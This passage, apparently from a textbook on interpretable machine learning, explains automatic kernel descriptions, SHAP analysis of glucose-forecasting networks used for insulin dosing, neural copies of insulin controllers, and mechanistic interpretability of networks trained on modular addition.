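*Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) presents ABCD, a system that searches for a kernel that fits the data and then describes it in English. ABCD builds kernels from five simple ones, for constants, straight lines, smooth curves, repeating patterns and random noise. Adding two kernels models the data as the sum of two independent curves, as in an additive model. Multiplying two kernels lets one modify the other, so a repeating kernel times a smooth one gives a pattern that repeats but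 slowly changes shape. ABCD can also switch part of the model on or off at a particular date.

The search starts from a model of pure noise. At each step ABCD tries adding, multiplying or replacing a part of the kernel, fits the parameters of each candidate and keeps the one with the best score. The score rises with better fit and falls with each extra parameter. For a series of 144 monthly figures, a new parameter has to make the data at least √144 = 12 times as probable to be worth including.

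### An automatic report on airline passengers

The monthly numbers of international airline passengers, a standard test series, have 144 values. ABCD chose a kernel that is the sum of four parts, and turned each into a phrase:

| Part of the kernel | Phrase, slightly shortened | Variation explained so far |
|---|---|---|
| line | a linearly increasing function | 85.4% |
| smooth × repeating × line | an approximately periodic function, period 1.0 years, with growing amplitude | 98.5% |
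| smooth | a smooth function | 99.8% |
| noise × line | uncorrelated noise with growing standard deviation | 100.0% |

The wording follows fixed rules. In each product, one kernel supplies the noun and the others supply modifiers. If there is a repeating kernel, it becomes the noun. In the second row, it gives "periodic function", the smooth kernel gives "approximately" and the linear kernel gives the growing amplitude. Because each modifier always has the same effect, the phrases describe what the model contains. In this respect they are more faithful than the explanations of Bayesian networks, since those explanations approximate the calculation.

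Lloyd and colleagues had to choose the simple kernels with readers in mind. The usual repeating and straight-line kernels each include a hidden constant. A constant could then move from one part of a model to another without changing the forecast, much as the curves of an additive model can shift up and down against each other. This made the uncertainty band around each part far too wide, so they removed the constants. They also left out a popular kernel that mixes long trends and short wobbles in one curve, because nobody could describe the result simply.

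ABCD found a 10.8-year cycle and a flat stretch from 1643 to 1716 in yearly figures for the sun's output from 1610 to 2011. Both are real, since the sun has a known 11-year cycle and sunspots almost vanished between 1645 and 1715. But the kernel had eight parts, and the first six explained 99.7% of the variation. The automatic report includes a useful warning that the later parts may be noise or artefacts of the search, but the reader has to decide which of them to ignore. A program that searches for formulas found neither the cycle nor the flat stretch in the same data.

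To test forecasting, Lloyd and colleagues fitted each method to the first 90% of each of 13 series and compared its errors on the rest. They ran ABCD in two versions, an unrestricted one and a more readable one that discouraged kernels with many parts. They divided each method's error by the smallest error on that series. The median ratio was 1.07 for the unrestricted version, 1.45 for the readable version and 1.54 for the best rival. On the airline series, the ratio was 1.14 for the unrestricted version and 2.1 for the readable one. It was 32 for a single smooth kernel, for the reason the 1950 example suggests.

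The phrases describe the trend, the period and how the uncertainty grows, and the accompanying graphs show each part with its uncertainty band. The arithmetic behind a forecast is much harder to follow, because it is a weighted sum of all 144 measurements, and finding the weights means solving 144 equations at once. ABCD also keeps only the best candidate at each step of its search, so a reader cannot tell from the final description whether a quite different kernel scored almost as well. Lloyd and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the reports.

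The phrases also do not give causes. "A linearly increasing function" supports a reasonable forecast of next year's passengers, but time is the model's only input, so an airline could not use the model to predict the effect of raising fares.

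## Neural networks that forecast glucose and dose insulin

A model that helps someone with type 1 diabetes choose an insulin dose needs insulin and food among its inputs, and it must correctly predict how each affects glucose. Khadem, Nemat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* that glucose forecasts warn patients in time to eat or inject insulin, and guide pumps that dose automatically. Their review reports that data-driven models have become especially popular for forecasting glucose.

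### Two networks with almost the same error

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two recurrent neural networks to forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Recurrent networks read a series step by step and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps. Each network had one layer of 64 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which use trained gates to control what is added to the summary and what is removed. Every five minutes the networks received a glucose sensor reading, the insulin delivered and the carbohydrate eaten.

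All the data came from one woman with type 1 diabetes, aged between 40 and 60. The team used her first six weeks of records for training and the last ten days for testing. They chose her from a dataset of 12 people because she logged her meals carefully. Another participant logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals, and a network can't learn how food affects glucose from records that incomplete.

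The plain network received the three inputs as recorded. The other had an extra layer in front, which used population-average curves for how insulin and food act over time. Training did not change these curves. The layer converted the insulin record into the amount still active in the body, and the meal record into the amount of carbohydrate that had not yet reached the blood. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a dose is still active after two hours and 25% after four. Someone who took 5 units at noon and 2 units at 2 pm then has 0.25 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.45 active units at 4 pm.

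| Network | Error at 30 minutes | Error at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 21.43 mg/dl | 33.16 mg/dl |
| with the fixed layer | 21.67 mg/dl | 33.45 mg/dl |

The error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reading. The two networks were about equally accurate, with the plain one very slightly ahead. But the plain network forecast higher glucose when given more insulin.

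### Why insulin seemed to raise glucose

People with type 1 diabetes usually inject insulin when they eat, in proportion to the carbohydrate in the meal. Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dl, each unit of insulin lowers it by 30, and a patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. The patient takes 6 units with a 60-gram meal, and glucose rises by 240 − 180 = 60 mg/dl. A model in which carbohydrate does nothing and each unit of insulin *raises* glucose by 10 gives the same forecast as the correct model for every meal. If the patient takes 2 units without eating, the correct model forecasts a fall of 60 and the other a rise of 20.

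Real records are less extreme, but when the forecast is short, getting insulin's effect wrong still adds little to the training error. The rapid-acting insulin in pumps starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Recent glucose readings already provide most of the information needed for a 30-minute forecast. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) is about this tendency of deep networks to rely on past glucose.

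The fixed layer helped because insulin and food act on different timescales. After the conversion, the two inputs no longer rose and fell together, so training could separate their effects. The layer supplied only the timing, so the network still had to learn from the data that insulin lowers glucose and food raises it.

Testing whether adding insulin to the inputs improves accuracy wouldn't have exposed the problem either. *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), a comparison of glucose forecasters on a large dataset, found that insulin and carbohydrate records improved forecasts, mostly after meals, and that insulin usually helped more. The wrong model in the example above would also forecast better with insulin records, because they show when a meal has taken place.

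### SHAP, worked by hand

To find out what each network did with its inputs, Prendin and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a post-hoc method that splits a single forecast into contributions from the inputs. It rests on a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the forecast is the winnings. The contribution of input j is

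φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. v(S) is the average forecast when we know only the inputs in S. The difference in the second bracket is how much the average forecast changes when we also learn j. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. So φⱼ is the average change in the forecast from learning j, over every order in which we could learn the inputs.

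Take a forecast that is a weighted sum with two inputs (invented numbers):

forecast = 20 + 0.9 × glucose − 10 × insulin

Suppose glucose averages 150 mg/dl, insulin averages 1 unit, and the two are unrelated. We want to explain a moment when glucose is 200 mg/dl and insulin is 3 units.

| What we know | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| neither input | 20 + 135 − 10 = 145 |
| glucose only | 20 + 180 − 10 = 190 |
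| insulin only | 20 + 135 − 30 = 125 |
| both | 20 + 180 − 30 = 170 |

Learning glucose raises the forecast by 45 whether we learn it before insulin (from 145 to 190) or after (from 125 to 170), so its average contribution is +45. Insulin changes the forecast by −20 in either order. The two contributions add up to +25, the gap between this forecast of 170 and the average forecast of 145.

In a weighted sum, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and each input contributes its weight times its distance from its average, here 0.9 × 50 and −10 × 2. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on another, so different orders give different answers and the formula averages over them. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, so software usually approximates the formula.

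Prendin and colleagues computed these contributions across the training data. The latest glucose reading mattered most in both networks. In the plain network at 30 minutes, high insulin tended to raise the forecast, while carbohydrate sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. At 60 minutes, carbohydrate had the right effect, but insulin still did not lower the forecast. With the fixed layer, carbohydrate mostly raised the forecast and insulin mostly lowered it at both horizons. At one dinner with about 90 grams of carbohydrate and more than 5 units of insulin, the contributions were 0.76 for carbohydrate, −0.27 for insulin and −0.1 for glucose (the paper gives no units).

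### Letting the networks choose a dose

The team then built a simple program that used each network's forecasts to suggest extra insulin. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180 mg/dl, the program tried a range of doses and chose the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (forecast − 120)² + 10 × dose²

The first term penalises a forecast far from the target of 120, and the second penalises large doses. Suppose a network forecasts 220 with no extra insulin, 180 with 2 units and 140 with 4. The costs are 10,000, 3,640 and 560, so the program suggests 4 units. If the forecasts are 220, 230 and 240 instead, the costs are 10,000, 12,140 and 14,560, and the program suggests no extra insulin. This will always happen when glucose is high and the network forecasts that insulin raises it, because each extra unit increases both terms.

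Prendin and colleagues tested the program on five eight-hour periods after meals, chosen because the patient had eaten nothing more and taken no corrections. With the plain network, the program suggested no corrections, and glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl for a median of 60.9% of the time, as in the original records. With the fixed layer, the 30-minute forecasts led to a median of one correction of 4.3 units and raised the median time in range to 80.7%. The 60-minute forecasts raised it to 79.2%. The median time below 70 mg/dl was zero in every case.

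Five periods from one patient are very little evidence for the size of this gain, and nobody injected the suggested doses. The resulting glucose levels were simulated with a physiological model that adds equations for injected insulin and digestion to the minimal model. In that model insulin lowers glucose by construction, so a program that suggested moderate doses at high glucose was almost bound to look better than one that suggested none. The size of the improvement depends on the fitted insulin sensitivity, which glucose records often determine poorly.

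The test shows, though, that two networks with almost the same accuracy can give opposite advice. The error led to inaction in this program, but it could have been dangerous in one that also treated low glucose, because insulin would have looked like a way to raise glucose.

### What SHAP can get wrong

Prendin and colleagues noticed the fault only because they already knew that insulin lowers glucose. They warn that SHAP relates inputs to a model's output and should not be used to infer causes. For example, if a patient often eats before exercise, and exercise lowers glucose, SHAP may assign carbohydrate a negative contribution.

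Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that a contribution with a surprising sign does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the model. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's glucose for diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15%. Carbohydrate averages 60 grams, and eating one breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes.

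Suppose the glucose reading is 139. After a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a healthy person would average 109 and a person with diabetes 149, so the probability of diabetes is 91%. After 110 grams, the averages are 129 and 169, and the probability is 0.3%. If we did not know the amount of carbohydrate, it would be 57%. The Shapley value of the 110-gram breakfast is the change in probability from learning the carbohydrate, averaged over the two orders in which we could learn the carbohydrate and the glucose. Learning the carbohydrate first does not change the probability. Learning it second changes the probability by 0.3 − 57, so the Shapley value is half of that, about −28 percentage points.

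A big breakfast explains away the high reading, as fault B explained away the alarm. The model is right to use carbohydrate in this way, but a reader who mistakes its contribution for a causal effect might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the formula that sets the other inputs by intervention, as an analyst does when deleting arrows in a Bayesian network. This version gives breakfast a contribution of zero, but it requires a causal diagram, which observations alone generally cannot supply.

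Series of readings add a difficulty that a two-line calculation shows. A simple way to forecast glucose is to continue the latest change:

forecast = 2 × latest reading − previous reading

Suppose a rule forecasts glucose by adding the latest change to the latest reading. If the last two readings were 200 and 202 and the average is 150, the forecast is 204. If the two readings are treated as unrelated, the formula gives the latest one a contribution of 2 × 52 = +104 and the previous one −50, so high glucose five minutes earlier appears to lower the forecast. If the inputs are instead the latest reading and the latest change, the forecast is still 204, but the contributions are +52 and +2, which makes sense. To get the first pair of contributions, the method also has to average over sequences such as 90 followed by 202, which a body could not produce in five minutes.

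*Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor-Based Comparative Framework* (2026) therefore checks SHAP explanations of predicted high glucose for faithfulness and stability. It also raises and lowers the recent glucose readings to see how each model responds. Changing an input is a simpler way than SHAP to find out how a network will respond to a different dose. This test would have exposed the plain network's flaw immediately, as happened when the dosing program tried one dose after another. The test shows only how the network responds, so someone still has to compare that response with the body's.

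Newer forecasters make part of that comparison easier. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) learns its time curves from data, whereas Prendin's fixed layer had them built in. The learned curves peak at about 30 minutes for carbohydrate, 65 for insulin, 115 for fat and 145 for protein. The insulin peak agrees with the one to two hours that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues give for injected insulin. A physiologist can check these numbers without examining the rest of the network. Income also influences the forecasts, but the caution about causes applies again, since income does not act on blood glucose the way a meal does.

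### Networks that copy an insulin controller

Prendin's networks forecast glucose, and a formula set the dose. Other networks output the dose itself, and engineers train them to imitate a controller that already works, usually a model predictive controller. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) describes the one at the University of Virginia. Every five minutes, it takes the latest sensor data and uses equations for glucose and insulin to calculate the effects of different dose sequences. It picks the sequence that minimizes its objective function within set limits, delivers only the first dose, and starts again at the next reading.

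A toy version shows how a network can copy this. Suppose that without extra insulin glucose will end up d mg/dl above target, that each unit lowers it by 20, and that a dose must lie between 0 and 3 units. The controller minimises

(d − 20 × dose)² + 100 × dose²

Calculus gives dose = 0.04 × d, limited to between 0 and 3 units. When d is 50 the dose is 2 units, and when d is 80 the formula gives 3.2, which the limit reduces to 3. Two neurons reproduce this exactly. One computes 0.04d and the other 0.04d − 3, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network subtracts the second output from the first, so for d = 80 the dose is 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.

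With linear equations and squared penalties, the exact solution always consists of joined straight pieces, as here. A real controller can have far too many pieces for a pump to store, so engineers run a program that finds each dose by repeated approximation, which uses power and takes an unpredictable number of steps. Networks of such neurons also compute joined straight pieces, and they need much less memory than storing the pieces would. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, had earlier trained networks to imitate a predictive controller because small medical devices could not run its calculations.

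The training examples come from running the original controller. Castillo and colleagues point out that a network trained on raw simulations is less accurate in rare situations, which here may include the dangerous ones. They discarded near-duplicate examples and kept more examples where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose a lot. This made their copies of the controller four times as accurate. Two of the networks received regulatory clearance for testing in people.

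Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia ran a randomised crossover trial comparing the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas with the system it copies. The protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists safety and feasibility as the trial's purpose. According to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, fifteen adults each spent one 20-hour session in a hotel on each system. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this trial and a later one of a more compact network, AIDANET.

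| | Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| time between 70 and 180 mg/dl | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| time below 70 mg/dl | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dl | 132.3 mg/dl |
| time to compute a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

The trial was too small to prove that the neural-network copy is as good as the original algorithm. Better evidence comes from running both in the background on identical inputs, where their doses differed by 0.031 units an hour on average. Even if every difference had been in the same direction, the total would have been about 0.6 units over a session. The network had learned from about 4.5 million simulated days.

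The miniaturized AIDANET takes up 11 Kb, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the other 1% comes to about 20 doses a week. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults who used the system for a week in daily life spent 66.4% of the time in range, compared with 63.3% in a week of usual care. Usual care meant commercial pumps, so this result does not show whether the smaller version performs differently from the original.

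### What the copy leaves out

The toy controller contains two separate numbers, the 20 mg/dl that a unit of insulin removes and the penalty of 100 on large doses. The network contains only 0.04, which combines them. An effect of 10 with a penalty of 150 also gives 0.04, so, as in the motor problem, no one can tell from the doses alone how sensitive to insulin the controller assumed the patient to be. If the patient becomes half as sensitive, an engineer changes 20 to 10 in the equations and the rule becomes 0.05d. In the two-neuron network, someone could still work out which weights to change. AIDANET's 11 Kb has room for fewer than 3,000 four-byte numbers, but none of them has to correspond to insulin sensitivity or any other quantity a doctor could name.

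Some quantities remain explicit because they are inputs. Castillo and colleagues train on everything the original algorithm needs to calculate a dose, so if that includes a patient's insulin sensitivity, the copy can respond to a new value. AIDANET has a separate module that scales doses to the person. Assumptions that never vary in the training examples become implicit in the weights.

A trained network also handles dose limits differently. In the original, the search program must satisfy a limit such as "no more than 3 units" in every situation, and mathematicians can prove how far its answer may be from the ideal one. The network follows the limit only as closely as it has learned to. Some designs enforce the limit with a final step that moves any forbidden dose to the nearest permitted one. Kovatchev and colleagues called for rigorous training and safety supervision from outside the network.

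Correcting a mistake takes longer too. Caruana and colleagues could redraw the asthma curve in their pneumonia model, but these networks have no such curve. Engineers have to correct the original controller, generate new examples, train again and repeat the checks. They can do this only because they kept the original, which is the main advantage a copy has over Prendin's plain network. They can also check any doubtful dose by running both algorithms on the same inputs. If the doses agree, the original's forecast and limits explain the dose, and if they differ, the network failed to copy the controller correctly. Simulated training examples can also vary insulin and meals separately, which can keep a copy from confusing their effects the way the plain network did.

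The explanation is still only as good as the original controller's equations. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues note that predictive controllers do worse when their model does not match a patient's insulin sensitivity, meals or activity, and a faithful copy will make the same mistakes. They list lack of transparency among the major barriers to controllers that learn their own strategy, and suggest that machine learning may, for now, be more useful for reducing the computation that proven controllers need than for replacing them.

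Transparency may also matter where a patient has to approve each dose. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of ABC4D, a calculator that adapts meal doses by comparing new meals with past cases. Participants accepted 78.7% of its suggestions and 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better with ABC4D. The reviewers suspect that trust played a part and recommend more transparency, but the trial did not test whether explanations would have led participants to accept more suggestions.

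## A small neural network whose algorithm was worked out: modular addition

Prendin and colleagues discovered how their glucose network treated insulin by studying its outputs rather than its weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from the weights what algorithm a trained network carries out and which parts perform each step. Its best-known success is explaining a small network that adds numbers as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained and analyzed this network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

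### The task and the network

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so the numbers run from 0 to 112 and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

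The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in large language models. It turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 values learned in training. An attention step then combines the embeddings of the two numbers, a and b. The attention weights depend on the inputs, so the network can in effect multiply one input by the other. The result passes through 512 neurons. An output layer then scores each of the 113 candidate answers, and the highest-scoring one is the network's answer. The network has a little over 200,000 trained weights.

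The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Memorising the training sums could not have produced correct answers to the others, so the weights had to contain some general method of adding.

### Adding angles

The method places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For each number a, the embedding holds cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order. With k = 14, each number lies 14 places on from the one before.

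Attention and the neurons then combine the two points, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score therefore peaks when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of the modulus.

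For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. The number 9 sits at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 sits at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first two identities give

cos = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock. Candidate c = 2 has the same cosine and sine, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Candidate c = 3, at 90°, scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.87.

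That is a narrow win, and a second circle widens it. Suppose each hour on the second circle is 150° (frequency 5):

| Candidate | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong one 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

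### The evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns. Any list of 113 values can be split into waves of 56 frequencies, and in the embedding only six of these had a noticeable size. Five of the six mattered later in the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

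They then compared the network's scores with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. With only five weights to fit, the sum accounted for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c.

Finally, they altered the network and measured its loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is zero if the network gives every right answer a probability of 1, and 4.7 if it gives all 113 candidates equal probability.

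| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| scores replaced by the formula | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| all frequencies except the key five removed from the scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| the neurons' signals at the key five removed | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any one of the others did not raise it. The formula did better than the network it describes, which suggests that the unexplained 5% was mostly noise.

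The account also explains the delayed jump. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies and how well it did without them. The adding method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 passes the memorised answers faded, because training included weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, and the adding method needed smaller weights overall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting where this way of tracking a hidden mechanism has worked most completely. Even so, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

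### A different algorithm for the same sums

The multiplication in the first two identities relies on attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a version with fixed, equal attention weights and a modulus of 59. It also learned the task perfectly and put the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently. The paper calls the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

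The Pizza method averages the two points. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the points are (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5), and their midpoint is (−0.433, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, or 2 o'clock. Every pair that adds to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 30° and 210°, and the area around each such line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices.

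A network can double an angle using absolute values, without multiplying its inputs. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the small network that found the distance between 7 and 4. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. At 210° it gives 0.37, while the exact value is 0.5, and more neurons give a closer match.

On a single circle, the method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, the pair 9 and 3 has the same midpoint as the pair 1 and 7, although the first adds up to 12 and the second to 8. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Using several circles makes up for this, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

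Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving the network only one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with its main circle alone, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles it got 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on a − b.

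Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock and those with wider layers tended to use the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Some seemed to use both. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. The threshold for "circular" was strict, so some of the rest may have had imperfect circles. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how those networks did the addition.

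So the training data do not determine which algorithm a network learns. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible sum and still compute it differently. As with the electric motor, we could not tell them apart from more records of inputs and answers, and would have to examine their internal workings.

### One description or several

Later researchers disagree about how much Pizzas and Clocks differ. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined 151 networks with fixed attention, which should all be Pizzas. In the one they studied most closely, the Clock formula matched the complete scores better than the Pizza formula did (0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Most neurons also carried a weak second wave at twice their main frequency. This wave is strongest where the two numbers lie opposite each other, which is where the Pizza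 method is weakest. The single-circle test had removed this correction. Whether such a network counts as a Pizza or a Clock therefore depends on whether one examines a single circle or the complete scores.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. To find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, it is enough to know that 14 leaves a remainder of 2 both when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The first remainder allows 2, 5, 8 and 11, the second allows 2, 6 and 10, and only 2 is on both lists. Because 113 is prime, no such exact lists exist, but each frequency still favours a band of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the answer is where the bands overlap. If they are right, the number of frequencies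 should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their experiments with many moduli fit this, except for one-layer networks without a trained embedding, which use nearly every frequency.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team compared hundreds of trained networks by the values arriving at the first layer of neurons. Networks of the supposed Clock and Pizza types, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples, looked almost identical there, and both types showed the disc of averaged points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

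That is convincing about the first layer, but the two networks behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues left each with a single circle. The template covers both because it leaves out how a network combines its inputs. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires the more detailed description.

Work from 2026 adds variation at a finer level:

- Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that networks without attention learned square waves, which jump between two values, in place of smooth ones. Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% wrong answers, and they got only 0.4% of new sums right. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and timing raised this to 95.8%. The ideal waves supplied a good part of the method, but they worked only because the waves in the failed networks were already lined up correctly.
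- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain which frequencies a network ends up with. Several frequencies grow in each neuron during training, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned wins, so the random starting weights decide. Each neuron's output is a poor guide to the answer, but the errors cancel across many neurons. Their proofs mostly concern neurons that square their input, while their experiments used the standard kind.
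- Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed the training rule and got the same algorithm each time a network generalised, but spread differently over the neurons. Ordinary training used the equivalent of 154 of 256 neurons in the first layer, and a rule that evened out the training signals used 254. The spread-out network coped better with deleted neurons, and the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast.

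An engineer who wanted to know what a particular neuron does would have to study that particular network, even with the algorithm in hand.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

These disputes are hard to settle partly because researchers judge explanations by how well a formula fits and what happens when they remove part of the network's computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a stricter test. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof that the network is right on at least a given percentage of inputs. The paper produced such proofs for tiny attention-only networks that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that a proof has to assume the worst about each small unexplained error, and these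 errors add up.

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the neurons in Pizza networks. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had treated these neurons as a black box. Yip and colleagues showed that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron, and that this area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). They could then prove a limit on the error without trying every sum. For the four frequencies of their main network, the proved limits were 48% to 70% of the size of the result, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The proof is valid, but its limits are more than ten times the actual errors, and they apply to the error of one step, not the accuracy of the whole network.

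Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved a bound on accuracy itself for a related task. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Using their explanation of how the networks work, they proved that 45 were at least 95% accurate. This took about 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. For roughly half of the networks they could prove nothing this way, and inspection showed that many of these did not work as the explanation described. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, each based on real patterns in the weights, gave no useful bound for any of the networks.

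An earlier team had supported one of those explanations by altering parts of a network. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support it. Nanda and colleagues' removal experiments show beyond reasonable doubt that the five frequencies carry the answer. Given Wu and colleagues' result, though, they are weaker evidence about how the neurons combine those frequencies, which is the part of the explanation that later papers revised.

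### Why this network could be read

This network's algorithm was easier to work out because it uses known mathematics. Writing a repeating quantity as a sum of waves is a standard technique, so once someone saw waves in the weights, trigonometric identities were an obvious thing to try. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a person's glucose responds to lunch. Progress was much slower where networks learned something that no textbook describes, as with Zhong and colleagues' non-circular embeddings.

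The network was also tiny, and its task had no noise and few enough inputs to check them all. Researchers could plot a neuron's output for every pair of inputs on a 113 by 113 grid, where a repeating pattern is easy to see. A forecaster that uses hours of glucose, insulin and meal data has far too many possible inputs to plot this way. Weight decay also helped by removing memorised answers that would have obscured the pattern.

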